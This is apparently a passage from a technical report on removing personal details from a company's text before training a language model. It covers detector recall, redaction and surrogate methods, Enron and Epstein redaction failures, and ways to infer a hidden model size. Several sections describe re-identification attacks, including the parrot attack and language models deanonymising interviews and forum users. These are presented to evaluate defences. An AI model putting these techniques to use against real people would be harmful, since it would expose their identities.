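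The closest measurements compare detection across languages. When an explanation came before the sensitive detail, Privacy Filter found 96 per cent of the sensitive tokens in English, 79 per cent in Hindi, and 72 per cent in Turkish and Arabic. Hsu and Berlin compared their detector with NVIDIA's on card, tax and social security numbers that two sets of labels agreed on. Their detector found all of these numbers in English and about 65 per cent in Hindi and Telugu. NVIDIA's found 66 per cent in English, 51 per cent in Telugu and 41 per cent in Hindi. Neither test measured how well detectors find Turkish or Hindi names in English sentences, which are more common in an international company that works in English.

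Odd formatting also causes misses. Privacy Filter found 63 per cent of the sensitive tokens when extra spaces broke up the details, and 69 per cent when people spelled them out in the phonetic alphabet ("charlie, oscar, lima"). It found 96 per cent in clipped names such as "J. Lin", although there were only 24 examples. It had more trouble with aliases. In one test, a speaker said that "marigold" would stand for an account number and gave the number under that label much later. Recall fell as the gap between the two grew. Colleagues use aliases in a similar way when they name a customer at the start of a long thread and then switch to a nickname.

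Program code contains personal details too, in lists of authors, comments and email addresses. OpenAI's test on code measured only credentials, so it doesn't show how well the filter finds personal details there. Programmers often refer to each other by username, as in "ask jmarsh before changing this", and detectors are known to handle usernames poorly. In 2024 engineers at Dialpad, which sells business phone and video services, found that Google's commercial detector consistently failed to flag usernames such as enigma52 and Mrbigchef.

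### Call transcripts at Dialpad

Dialpad wanted to fine-tune a language model on transcripts of its customers' calls. In *Data Anonymization for Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model Fine-Tuning on Call Transcripts*, Zhang, Paling and colleagues (2024) describe how the company adapted Google's detector for these transcripts. The paper is one of the few detailed accounts of a company scrubbing data and then training a model on it.

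Speech recognition often writes the name Mark as the lowercase verb "mark", which the detector then misses. Callers also spell out names, which appear in the transcript as A-L-P-H-A, and repeat digits of phone numbers, which breaks the usual format. The engineers added patterns for spelled-out words and short runs of digits. They gave the detector a dictionary of names from Dialpad's database of users and companies, and a list of words it had often mistaken for names. For usernames, they set it to search more closely within 100 characters of a phrase such as "user name", and the share it caught rose to as much as 66 per cent. They switched off the categories for dates, times, gender and ethnic group because of false alarms.

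Annotators then read 498 scrubbed conversations and marked the identifiers that remained. Each direct identifier counted 5 points, most indirect ones 2 or 3, and a fragment about half as much as the whole. For example, a conversation that still contained the speaker's company (2), surname (3) and part of an email address (1) would score 6. The average score was 1.0 and the standard deviation 2.0, but one meeting scored 20.

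Dialpad considered the scrub successful if the average score plus one standard deviation stayed below 5. It justified this rule by assuming that the scores follow a bell curve, but they can't, because a bell curve with this average and spread would put almost a third of the conversations below zero, the lowest possible score. A scrub can also pass with a low average while a few transcripts remain very revealing, and those transcripts matter most to the people in them.

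A second test was more convincing. A team of engineers, linguists, lawyers and a security adviser read another 200 scrubbed calls and tried to identify the speakers, using search engines and any remaining clues. They found leftover personal information in 19 calls but could not identify anyone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the data could train a model with "no risk" of exposing identifiable information. That claim is too strong. The company used about 13,000 of its conversations for training, and at the same rate more than 1,200 of them would contain leftover personal information. The team also worked mostly from public sources. A customer's colleague would need fewer clues, because they might already know, for example, which Mark handles refunds.

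### Enron's mailboxes, cleaned again and again

The closest public match to an internal corpus is Enron's email archive, which a US energy regulator published in 2003 after the company collapsed. Employees wrote the emails without expecting strangers to read them. Several groups have since tried to remove the personal details, so the archive shows how much one scrub can miss that later scrubs catch.

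In 2013 the software company Nuix cleaned a version of the Enron email dataset for EDRM, a body that sets standards for handling electronic evidence in court cases. EDRM (2013) announced that Nuix had removed more than 10,000 items, including 60 with credit card numbers, 572 with social security or other national identity numbers, 292 with dates of birth and 532 with medical, legal or similarly personal information. One item could expose many people, because some departments kept contact lists with hundreds of card numbers. Staff had also emailed copies of such files to their private addresses.

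Later that year another company, ZyLAB, searched the cleaned set and found more, according to AIIM's *Protecting privacy essential to protect your organization* (2013). Legal IT Professionals' *ZyLAB supports EDRM effort to protect the privacy of hundreds of individuals* reports that the new finds included documents with social security and card numbers, health information and tax forms. ZyLAB's software also classifies documents by appearance, which may be how it found forms that a text search had missed. Both companies sell such tools and had a reason to publicise their finds, but EDRM's co-founder George Socha thanked ZyLAB for them.

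In *The Enron Corpus*, Noever (2020) searched about 250,000 Enron messages and reported nearly 50,000 further items that might be personal information. About 96 per cent were dates and phone numbers, and Noever expected many false alarms, such as nine-digit postcodes that look like social security numbers. The messages also came from a separate research version of the corpus, so the finds don't measure what Nuix missed. Some items were plainly real, including the names, card numbers and expiry dates of eight people in one travel agency email. In all, Noever found 86 possible card numbers, 30 passport numbers and 70 web links with a password inside the address.

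EDRM withdrew its two older versions of the Enron email dataset because of the personal data in them, according to EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset*. Copies still circulate, and Intellekt based a recent release, *Enron FERC email corpus in native PST*, on one of them. Intellekt could not establish whether anyone had already cleaned its copy. It removed 1,015 of the 1.2 million messages and about 39,000 of the almost 500,000 attachments. Intellekt removed most of those attachments, 34,554, because the software could not extract any text from them. Of the roughly 5,500 messages and attachments removed for their content, four fifths contained home addresses or other private contact details.

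When Intellekt cleaned the Enron archive, it kept senders' names, office contact details, expired card numbers and old passwords, because it aimed to reduce the risk to individuals, not to make them anonymous. A model trained on the cleaned archive would therefore still be trained on the names of Enron's staff. Companies that read about a successful scrub should check what it was supposed to remove.

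### Documents inside pictures

DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion web images with captions, is a less close match, but it shows what a scrub misses when it covers only part of the data. Its curators blurred faces to protect privacy but did not scrub the text. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of the collection, extracted the text from the images and ran Presidio on that text and on the captions. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images. Many of its detections were wrong, so the researchers used them only to choose what to check by eye.

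Researchers found credit cards, driving licences, passports and birth certificates in the image collection. Their search for résumés returned 3,770 candidate images. Of the 3,634 they could still download, 805 showed a legible résumé that didn't look fake, and for 168 of those they found a matching person online. Scaling up gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 such résumés in the full collection. The true number is probably higher, because the search used only a few English keywords and the count excluded people without a public profile.

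The face blurring had failed on a much larger scale. In a sample of 100,000 images, the researchers found 854 with human faces where the curators' software had detected none, which suggests 100 to 119 million such images in the whole dataset. Most of the faces were small. The curators had reported a recall of about 90 per cent for their face detector in an earlier test, but at that rate it would still miss a large number of faces across billions of images. Detection software can also miss personal details in a company's screenshots, scanned contracts and slides.

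### Reading a benchmark score

A detector's recall depends on the texts it is tested on and on what the people who labelled them counted as a personal detail. Hsu and Berlin scored the same output against two sets of labels for AI4Privacy. Their detector found 92 per cent of the social security numbers according to their own labels, but 24 per cent according to the original ones. The original labels mark the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Hsu and Berlin require some supporting context, which is reasonable for software that raises alerts, but a scrub might do better to remove the code anyway.

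The same tool can perform very differently on different tests. Presidio found 90 per cent of the card numbers in Zafar and Nowaczyk's tidy examples. In *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026), which combines ten public datasets and accepts only exact matches, it found none of 23. This may be because some datasets contain made-up card numbers that fail the Luhn check. Presidio still had the highest overall score of the systems Jha compared, at 0.14 out of 1.

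A high average can also hide misses in the type of detail a company cares about most. Privacy Filter's 98 per cent counts tokens of all types together, so a long account number carries more weight than a short name. Recall counts mentions, but June Marsh cares whether her name survives anywhere. If a detector catches 95 per cent of mentions and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of 20 mentions is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. In practice, the errors cluster. A detector may find "June Marsh" every time but miss "june" every time, so fewer people are exposed than if errors were independent, but their names are missed repeatedly.

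Most of these benchmarks consist of invented sentences packed with personal details. A company's files have long stretches without any, and they also contain project names, usernames and private jokes that appear in no public dataset. The published scores are useful for ruling out weak tools, but a company can't use them to estimate how many names its own scrub will miss.

Training a detector further on a modest amount of the company's own text helps a lot. When de Bourcy and colleagues trained Privacy Filter on a tenth of SPY's training examples, its recall on SPY rose from 79.5 to 96 per cent. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, found that an older and smaller model overtook the filter after training on about 500 labelled examples of invented English text, or about 1,000 of invented medical text. A few people could label that many messages within days. They would have to set some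 aside for testing, because a detector's score on its training examples is a poor guide to its performance on the rest of the corpus.

A company can also search the corpus for every name, username and email address in its staff directory, which no benchmark supplies. This is similar to searching for its own valid keys, and Dialpad's dictionary of users worked on the same principle. The search would find June Marsh's name however strange the sentence around it. It would work less well for a colleague whom everyone calls Mark, because deleting the word everywhere would also delete the verb "mark". The directory is also unlikely to include former employees, job applicants or customers' relatives.

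## Redaction: deleting, masking or replacing what was found

Detection produces only a list of positions and labels, such as "characters 86 to 95, person". A separate step deletes, masks or replaces the text at those positions, and a company can change that step without changing its detector. No redaction method removes a name that the detector missed, but the method affects how easily a reader will notice that name and how much a model can learn from the text around it.

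### Seven ways to treat one sentence

The engineer's message ends with "Whoever moved over from the Zurich office in March can explain why." Suppose a detector has marked "Zurich" and "March".

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop the document | (the whole message disappears) |
| Delete the span | Whoever moved over from the office in can explain why. |
| Typed placeholder | Whoever moved over from the [PLACE] office in [DATE] can explain why. |
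| Consistent pseudonym | Whoever moved over from the Porto office in May can explain why. (Zurich becomes Porto in every document.) |
| Random surrogate | Whoever moved over from the Leeds office in August can explain why. (The next mention of Zurich becomes some other city.) |
| Generalisation | Whoever moved over from an office in a European city earlier this year can explain why. |
| Rewriting by a language model | A colleague who transferred recently can explain why. |

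Dropping the whole document is the safest operation, but it also prevents the model from learning useful facts, such as that the second reward model failed. A company that dropped every message containing a name would remove most of its incident reports and handovers from the training data, so its model would know little about what goes wrong.

Deleting only the sensitive text keeps the rest of the message but teaches the model broken sentences, with no sign that anything is missing. Replacing the text with a placeholder that names its type, such as [PLACE], avoids this. Such a placeholder is often called a mask. The model can still learn that people move between offices, although it may start writing [PLACE] in its own answers. Placeholders also hide which mentions refer to the same person. "[PERSON] told [PERSON] that [PERSON] had the logs" could involve two people or three.

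Deleting a value or replacing it with a placeholder doesn't hide it if the context gives it away. When the US Justice Department released its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, it apparently blacked out a name in a photo caption, leaving "Jesus, Mary and (REDACTED)", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Any reader or language model can fill in Joseph. Placeholders also show an attacker where to guess. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a small trial in which Claude tried to recover the original details from scrubbed messages, and succeeded for 1.53 per cent of the values behind placeholders and none of those behind surrogates.

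A consistent pseudonym is a surrogate that the program uses every time the same person or thing appears. If "Porto" replaces the name of an office in another city, the model can still learn how that office works, but it may then repeat those facts about the real Porto. It may also repeat facts about a person given an invented name as if they were about a real person with that name.

Random surrogates replace each mention with a newly invented value. Each sentence reads naturally, but the values may contradict one another or the surrounding text. Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, tested several methods on Spanish medical case reports. Replacing ages with random ones changed language models' accuracy at identifying a patient's age group by 14 to 23 percentage points, while blanking the ages out changed it by 5 to 7. Accuracy at identifying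 diagnoses hardly changed under any method. More careful replacement can preserve some of the relationships between values. In the clinical notes released with *SHIELD* (2026), all of a patient's dates shift by the same number of days, between 3 and 90, so the intervals between events stay correct.

Generalisation replaces the detail with a vaguer but true description, so it doesn't teach the model anything false. The difficulty is choosing how vague to be. For example, "a European city" still identifies the office if the company has only one in Europe.

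Rewriting can remove clues that no detector would mark, such as the fact that the colleague moved at all. But a language model may change the technical content, for example by turning "it made things worse" into "it didn't help". Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025) note in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* that language models write more natural replacements than simpler programs but cost more to run and are harder to audit.

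### Keeping records linked

Referential integrity means the same person or thing keeps the same replacement across all records. Consistent pseudonyms preserve it, but random surrogates and plain placeholders don't. Four invented records about June Marsh show the difference.

| Original | Consistent pseudonym | Random surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| June Marsh has the old logs. | Dana Cole has the old logs. | Dana Cole has the old logs. |
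| June Marsh wrote the script that reads them. | Dana Cole wrote the script that reads them. | Ruth Adler wrote the script that reads them. |
| June Marsh is at the clinic on Tuesdays. | Dana Cole is at the clinic on Tuesdays. | Ivy Brandt is at the clinic on Tuesdays. |
| June Marsh's promotion is on hold. | Dana Cole's promotion is on hold. | Nora Flint's promotion is on hold. |

With the consistent pseudonym, a model can learn that the person who keeps the logs also wrote the script, which is a useful fact about how the team works. But a colleague who knows that June has the logs can work out that Dana Cole is June, and so learns about the clinic and the promotion. With random surrogates, the same colleague learns nothing new from the first record and can't connect it to the others.

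Links also help a reader who isn't certain of any single fact. Suppose a laboratory has 400 people, each record fits one in ten of them, and the facts are unrelated. One record leaves 40 candidates, two linked records leave about 4, and three usually leave only the right person.

In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested how well software can exploit such links in Enron's emails. Their attack compared the words around a person in one message with the words around 3,697 candidates in other messages. On the original text, it ranked the right person first 72 per cent of the time. After replacement with consistent surrogates, the figure fell to 0.9 per cent, or 3.9 per cent if the attacker first trained on labelled examples. Both figures are still far above the 0.03 per cent expected by chance. The attack compared only vocabulary, so the result is weak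 evidence about whether a colleague could recognise someone from a remembered detail, such as a clinic visit every Tuesday.

The program in that test also linked names unreliably. It ignored capital letters, titles and punctuation when choosing a surrogate, so it treated "Dr. Weber" and "weber" as the same person but "Weber" and "Kay Weber" as different people. As a result, people's surrogates changed between messages in 37.7 per cent of cases. The opposite error, in which different entities share one surrogate, affected 17.3 per cent of organisations. A company could reduce the first error by using its staff directory to match full names, usernames and nicknames before it replaces them.

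The program also needs to pick the same surrogate for a name each time without keeping a list that someone could steal. Maier and colleagues computed a code from each name and a secret key, and used the code to select the surrogate. If the code depended on the name alone, an attacker could run every name in the staff directory through the same computation and see which surrogate came out. An attacker might instead guess that the most frequent surrogates stand for the most common real names. When the researchers tried this attack with a public list of name frequencies, it identified nobody in any of the four collections they tested.

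A company can keep a pseudonym consistent within one conversation or document rather than across the whole corpus. This preserves who asked and who answered, which is probably enough for most training. It also avoids linking June's clinic appointments to her logs, unless both come up in the same conversation.

### Hiding a missed name among invented ones

Surrogates may also protect the names that a detector misses. In a file full of [PERSON] labels, a surviving "June Marsh" is obviously real. In a file full of invented names, it looks like another invention. Researchers call this "hiding in plain sight", and Stanford's medical school relies on it when it shares clinical notes, according to *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research*. The argument depends on several assumptions:

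- The invented names look like real ones.
- The missed names look like the ones the detector found.
- The real name doesn't stand out by how often it appears.
- The reader has no other way to check which names are real.

Bao and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the replacement tool they tested, provide evidence on the first two assumptions. Eleven detectors found 75.9 per cent of the original values and 74.7 per cent of the tool's surrogates, so the surrogates looked about as real as the originals to software. Values from Faker, a free program that generates fake data, were slightly easier to detect than real ones, which could help an attacker tell them apart. The results supported the second assumption less well. The detectors found only 59.3 per cent of the details the tool had left in place, which suggests that missed details tend to be unusual, although some were of kinds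 the tool doesn't try to replace.

The third assumption often fails with consistent pseudonyms. Osborne and colleagues give the example of a patient called Sandy whose name appears six times in a note. A consistent method replaces each mention with Sara. If the detector missed a seventh mention, the note would contain six Saras and one Sandy, and a reader could easily guess which name was real. Random replacement might produce Kim, Nisha, Cathy, Maria, Hannah and Lin, and one Sandy would not stand out among them. But if the detector missed two mentions, Sandy would stand out as the only name that appears twice.

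Their solution is to toss a coin at each mention and either repeat the last surrogate or choose a new one. One run produced Sara, Sara, Ann, Maria, Maria and Maria, so Sandy could appear up to three times without being the most frequent name. Osborne and colleagues simulated this method on hospital notes. With consistent pseudonyms, they counted any missed identifier as a leak. With the coin toss, they counted a document as leaking if a missed identifier appeared more often than the most repeated surrogate. When the detector missed 0.1 per cent of identifiers, 27.1 per cent of documents leaked with consistent pseudonyms and 0.1 per cent with the coin toss. At a higher miss rate, the figures were 94.2 and 57.7 per cent. The abstract gives that rate as 0.5 per cent, probably a misprint for 5 per cent. Half of the documents had 224 or fewer critical identifiers, and at 0.5 per cent a document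 with 224 would have only a 67 per cent chance of containing a miss.

These results count leaks by definition, without testing whether anyone could find them. Tests with attackers are more mixed. Osborne and colleagues cite evidence that human readers miss about 70 per cent of the real identifiers left among surrogates. Software does much better with a method known as a parrot attack. The attacker labels everything that looks like an identifier, real or invented, in half of the released notes and trains a detector on those labels. Because most of the labelled items are surrogates, the new detector learns to find the kinds of detail the original detector found. Any identifier it misses in the other half is therefore likely to be one the original detector missed too.

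In a test on 800 outpatient notes from a health system in Washington State, the attacker correctly picked out 211 (68 per cent) of the 310 real identifiers that remained. The attacker also wrongly picked out 191 surrogates, so only about half of the guesses were right. Surrogates therefore hid about a third of the missed identifiers and made the attacker unsure of the rest, whereas placeholders would have left all 310 recognisable as real.

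Maier and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120B, a language model, a passage from a court judgment and ten candidate names for one person in it. The model chose correctly 99.5 per cent of the time on the original text, 34 per cent with placeholders and 11 per cent with surrogates, where chance is 10 per cent. But an attacker who knows that the names are fake can do as well with surrogates as with placeholders, because replacing every surrogate with [PERSON] reproduced the placeholder version exactly.

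Maier and colleagues suspect that the model had been trained on the public judgments and recalled the names. On hospital letters, which are not public, it did little better than chance with either method. A company's internal messages are more like the hospital letters, unless the attacker's model has been trained on an unscrubbed copy of them.

The last assumption is the hardest for a company to meet. Colleagues know one another, and anyone with the staff directory can see that June Marsh works there and Dana Cole doesn't. The company could draw its surrogates from the directory, but the model would then learn false information about what real employees said and did. Hiding in plain sight is also useless for credentials, since an attacker can try every key.

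### Black boxes over live text

Some redactions cover the text without deleting it. In 2021 the attorney general's office of the US Virgin Islands filed an amended version of its 2020 lawsuit against Epstein's estate, with black boxes over several passages. Anyone could copy the words under the boxes and paste them into a new document. Lawyers attached the filing to another case in 2022, and the Justice Department posted it again in December 2025. People on social media drew attention to the fault only after that, according to Cohen in *Botched Epstein redactions trace back to Virgin Islands’ 2020 civil racketeering case*. *A case study in PDF forensics* (Wyatt, 2025) examined a sample of the files that the department had newly prepared that month and found that the sample was properly redacted.

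This kind of failure matters for training because the software that extracts text from a PDF usually reads the words under a black box. A reviewer sees only the box and approves the document, and the model then trains on the words under it. Companies should therefore check the extracted text, even if someone has already redacted the document.

Even properly removing words from a PDF can leave a trace. Levchenko (2022), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, found that small shifts in the position of the remaining characters can reveal which name was removed. An attacker tries each name on a list and keeps those that reproduce the spacing. This is mainly a danger when a company publishes the PDF, because extracting plain text normally discards exact positions.

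Redaction on paper can also fail. In 2023 Sony exposed confidential facts about its PlayStation business because someone had redacted documents with a black marker pen, according to the National Security Archive.

### What a text-only scrub skips

A scrub that reads only the main text of each file will miss any sensitive details elsewhere in it. ICO's *How do we avoid an accidental breach when personal information is ‘hidden’* (2025), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, lists many places where such details can be hidden. Metadata, the information that software stores about a file, can include its author, the route an email took, and the coordinates where someone took a photograph. Documents may also contain comments and tracked changes. Microsoft's Document Inspector can find these, but it can't detect white text on a white background or text under a shape.

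A file can still contain earlier versions of its content. Software can save changes to a PDF by adding them to the end and leaving the original content in place. The first of the Epstein files that Wyatt examined had two such additions. It also contained a record of the software that had processed it, which ordinary PDF programs could not detect. That record was harmless, but a deleted paragraph could survive in the same way. Code repositories and shared documents also keep old versions, so a password removed from the current version can remain in earlier ones.

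Embedded spreadsheets are easy to overlook, because pasting a chart of average salaries into a report may also paste in the whole workbook behind it. The ICO's companion guide to spreadsheets, *How do we avoid an accidental breach when personal information is hidden*, warns that an Excel pivot table, which summarises a larger table, can stay linked to the full data even after someone deletes the sheet that held it. Converting a worksheet to a plain text format shows all of its displayable content, including hidden rows, but drops any images, which need a separate check. In the Epstein files, for example, reporters found the face of an alleged underage victim on an investigators' chart.

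This hidden content doesn't reach the model if the extraction software leaves it out. It can still get through if training uses something the detector never read, such as raw files or a metadata field that another program adds later. The simplest protection is to run the detector on exactly the text and images that the model will receive.

Even a detector that reads every document can catch a name in one copy and miss it in another. *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* (Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo, 2026) describes names that the Justice Department had redacted in one version of a document but left exposed in another. The department withdrew several thousand documents after lawyers for nearly 100 victims complained about such failures. Companies also have many near-copies, because each email reply quotes the messages before it and people export the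 same plan in several formats. Removing duplicates before the scrub helps, as does searching the whole corpus for every name the detector finds.

A missed copy does the most damage when the company uses consistent pseudonyms. If the missed copy reads "June Marsh has the old logs" and the redacted copy reads "Dana Cole has the old logs", anyone who compares them can tell that Dana Cole is June Marsh in every other record.

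## Facts that can be inferred after the explicit mention is gone

Even if a scrub removes every name and key it looks for, a reader may still be able to work out what it removed. A perfect name detector would remove "June Marsh" from the engineer's message but leave the colleague from Zurich identifiable. This would not be a detector error, because the sentence about the colleague contains no person's name. A reader could still infer who the colleague is from the remaining text. Raising the detector's recall reduces missed items but does not prevent this kind of inference.

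*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who writes that they are 25 and were 9 when the first iPhone came out. If a tool deletes only the current age, a reader who knows that the iPhone came out in 2007 can still calculate it from the date of the comment.

### How ordinary details single someone out

Indirect identifiers don't identify anyone on their own, but a few of them together can single a person out. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that gender, birth date and postal code together identify between 63 and 87 per cent of people in the United States.

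A rough calculation shows why the share is so high. Suppose a postal district has 10,000 residents, half of them women. An 80-year span contains about 29,000 possible birth dates, so a woman in the district shares her exact birth date with 5,000 / 29,000 ≈ 0.17 other women on average. If births are spread evenly, the chance that no other woman in the district shares her birth date is e^−0.17, or about 84 per cent.

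The benchmark consists of 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Twelve law students in Oslo spent about 800 hours marking them. For each judgment, they received the name of one person to protect and worked through these steps:

1. Mark every phrase that contains personal information, starting from software's suggestions.
2. Decide whether each phrase can stay. If it can't, label it as a direct or an indirect identifier.
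3. Flag confidential matters, such as health or religion.
4. Link different mentions of the same person or thing.
5. Check another student's work on some of the judgments, if necessary by trying to find the person online.

A phrase counted as an indirect identifier if it stated a fact that an outsider might know or could find out. A date of birth or a hospital admission usually qualified, but the time of a trip to the grocery store did not. In one judgment about a dismissed microbiologist, a student masked the man's name, birth year, profession, employer, laboratory and city, but left "Director" visible.

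The students labelled 4.4 per cent of the benchmark's 155,006 phrases as direct identifiers and 63.4 per cent as indirect ones, and left the rest unmasked. Scrubbing only the direct identifiers would therefore remove about 6 per cent of the phrases they thought needed masking.

When two of the students marked the same judgment, they chose the same phrase and label only 67 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreements were not mistakes, because masking either the employer or the city may be enough to stop the two details from together identifying the person. Pilán and colleagues therefore kept each student's choices instead of merging them into one correct answer.

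The students had only outsiders in mind. Colleagues know more, so many more phrases in an internal corpus can act as indirect identifiers.

### What language models can work out

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models can cheaply infer personal details from indirect clues that people need time and skill to exploit. The researchers collected the comments of 520 Reddit users and spent about 112 hours labelling eight attributes, including age, income and location. GPT-4's first guess matched their labels 85.5 per cent of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 correctly guesses Melbourne, which is known for that manoeuvre.

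The researchers then ran the comments through an anonymiser from Microsoft's Azure service, which masked every place name it detected. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86 per cent to about 55. The anonymiser helped most when people had stated a fact outright. Accuracy fell from 85 to 44 per cent on the easiest attributes but only from 69 to 62 on the hardest, though very few labels were that hard. The researchers assigned the labels by reading the comments themselves, so these figures measure agreement with careful human readers, not with verified facts.

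In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker who already knows a few facts about someone can learn from scrubbed records. They split each original record into single claims, reworded three of them, and used a search program to find the scrubbed record that best matched those three. They then used a language model to assess how much of the original record the match still contained.

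Azure's tool for scrubbing personal information left 74 per cent of the information available in a set of patient descriptions from medical exam questions. This is less damning than it sounds, because the same test gave only 85 per cent for unscrubbed text, and much of what remained was symptoms and test results, which a medical dataset has to keep. The more worrying result is that the test's matching program still picked the right record 79 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent before scrubbing. A colleague who learned three facts about a patient in conversation could find the matching record and read the rest.

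Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested an attack that tries to infer a person's identity. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. The attack had to find each person's account among about 89,000.

A language model first summarised what each person's writing revealed. For each person, a search program picked the 100 accounts with the most similar summaries, and stronger models chose one of them or none. The attack then dropped any match for which the model's confidence fell below a cut-off. With the cut-off set so that 99 per cent of the remaining matches were right, the attack found 45.1 per cent of the accounts. Similarity search alone found 4.4 per cent, and an older method that compared fixed attributes,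 such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1 per cent.

The attack worked better with fewer candidates. When 90 per cent of matches had to be right, it identified 68 per cent of people among 1,000 candidates and 55 per cent among 89,000, and most companies have far fewer than 89,000 staff. It also worked better on people who had written more. In a separate test on film discussions, it identified 3 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts, but 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Consistent pseudonyms would therefore help such an attacker by linking each person's writing together.

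However, the people in the LinkedIn test had publicly linked their two profiles. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that success rates may be lower for people who are trying to hide. Some of the posts may also have been in the models' training data.

In another test, Lermen and colleagues gave a model web search and asked it to identify scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. It named 9 of 33 correctly, as far as the researchers could judge, and 2 wrongly. Similar searches for forum users cost $1 to $4 per person.

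Nobody can fully check a match between an anonymous interview and a real person, because the interviewee's identity is secret. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, avoided this problem by generating 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people. They removed all personal names and asked models to identify the subjects. The best models identified about 48 per cent of them. Three models identified between 15 and 28 per cent without searching the web, so blocking search would not fully prevent identification.

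Wen and Li then ran Presidio on 143 interviews that at least one model had identified. It changed only 0.42 per cent of the characters, and at least one model still identified the subject in 85.3 per cent of the interviews. Presidio found little to change because the clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a role combined with a project and a time period. The 85.3 per cent figure overstates the risk to an average employee, because it covers only people whose details are on the public web and whom a model had already identified.

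### Using an attacker to guide the edits

A scrub can use a language model to find the clues and decide what to edit, a method called adversarial anonymisation. In the version that Staab and colleagues proposed in 2024, one model acts as the attacker, guessing attributes from the text and giving its reasons. Another model edits the passages behind those guesses. This repeats with the edited text until the attacker can't infer anything or the process reaches a set number of rounds. After three rounds, the attacker's accuracy had fallen from 66.3 to 45.3 per cent.

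*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes a later system that also measures which words contributed most to the attacker's guess, so that the editor can target them.

The main drawback is lost meaning. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, measured this loss on 53 of Anthropic's interviews, all of which an earlier attack had matched to a person or a small group. Their system, AURA, first uses a model with web search to find details that could identify the speaker, such as an unusual project. It then runs the loop of guessing and editing to locate the risky passages, and rewrites only those. They had three models with web search try to re-identify the speakers from the rewritten interviews. To measure how much meaning survived, they had another model check how many of 4,758 pairs of facts it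 could still recover. Each pair linked something about the speaker to something they said.

| Method | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Pairs of facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| One rewrite by a language model, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 97% |
| One rewrite by a language model, brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87% |
| Staab and colleagues' loop | 10 to 12 | 66% |
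| AURA | 0 to 7 | 72 to 76% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

Random word replacement uses differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much the output can reveal about any one original word. At its strictest setting, it left no useful text. The detailed instructions protected people less than the brief ones, probably because they also specified what the model should preserve. AURA offers the best compromise in the table, but it still lost about a quarter of the pairs, and 53 interviews are too few to rank methods with similar results.

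A company also has to decide where to run the attacker. Sending unscrubbed messages to an outside provider would disclose exactly what the scrub should protect. Small models that run on the company's own machines avoid this but tend to edit too much. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, found that a small attacker often reports clues that aren't there, and the editor then deletes harmless text to remove them. They compare each round's loss of meaning with the resulting fall in the attacker's success:

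price of a round = loss of meaning / fall in attacker's success

Suppose the loss of meaning and the attacker's success are both measured from 0 to 1. If a round of editing removes 0.1 of the meaning and lowers the attacker's success by 0.2, the ratio of meaning lost to privacy gained is 0.5. If the next round removes another 0.1 but lowers the attacker's success by only 0.01, the ratio is 10. Duan and colleagues add a third model that checks each reported clue and stops the editing when none of them holds up. *GRASP* (2026) instead trains one small model to find clues, edit the text and judge its own edits.

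An AI laboratory avoids most of this difficulty because it can run its own large model. Its bigger problem is that the details that identify people in research notes are often the substance of the research. Attackers have matched Anthropic's scientists to their published papers using descriptions of their projects, and making those descriptions vaguer also removes what the model was supposed to learn.

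### A model's hidden size

The experiments so far concern people, but technical facts can be even easier to recover, because formulas connect them. Suppose a laboratory wants to keep a model's number of parameters secret. A scrub has replaced it with a placeholder in this invented note:

> The [SIZE] model saw 2 trillion tokens. Total training compute came to 8.4 × 10²³ operations.

An operation here is one addition or multiplication. For most language models, a standard approximation relates the three quantities:

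operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from counting the work for one token. As the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much work, or 4 operations. Rearranging the formula gives the hidden number:

parameters ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ / (6 × 2 × 10¹²) = 7 × 10¹⁰, or 70 billion

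For models that use only part of their parameters for each token, the rule gives roughly the number in use, not the total. Some training runs repeat calculations to save memory, which can raise the rule's multiplier from 6 to about 8. If the engineer counted the repeated work, the model would have 52.5 billion parameters. Even so, a competitor would have a good idea of the model's size.

Any two of the parameter count, the token count and the operation count give the third, so hiding the parameter count also requires removing one of the other two. If the laboratory has already published the token count, the operation count has to be removed from the note, because removing the token count would not help. If neither is public, it makes sense to remove whichever is harder to reconstruct from the rest of the corpus. If all three counts are secret, all three have to be removed.

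Removing one more number from this note is enough to block the calculation there, but it often isn't enough across a whole corpus, because the same answer may be inferred from other documents.

| Left somewhere in the corpus | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
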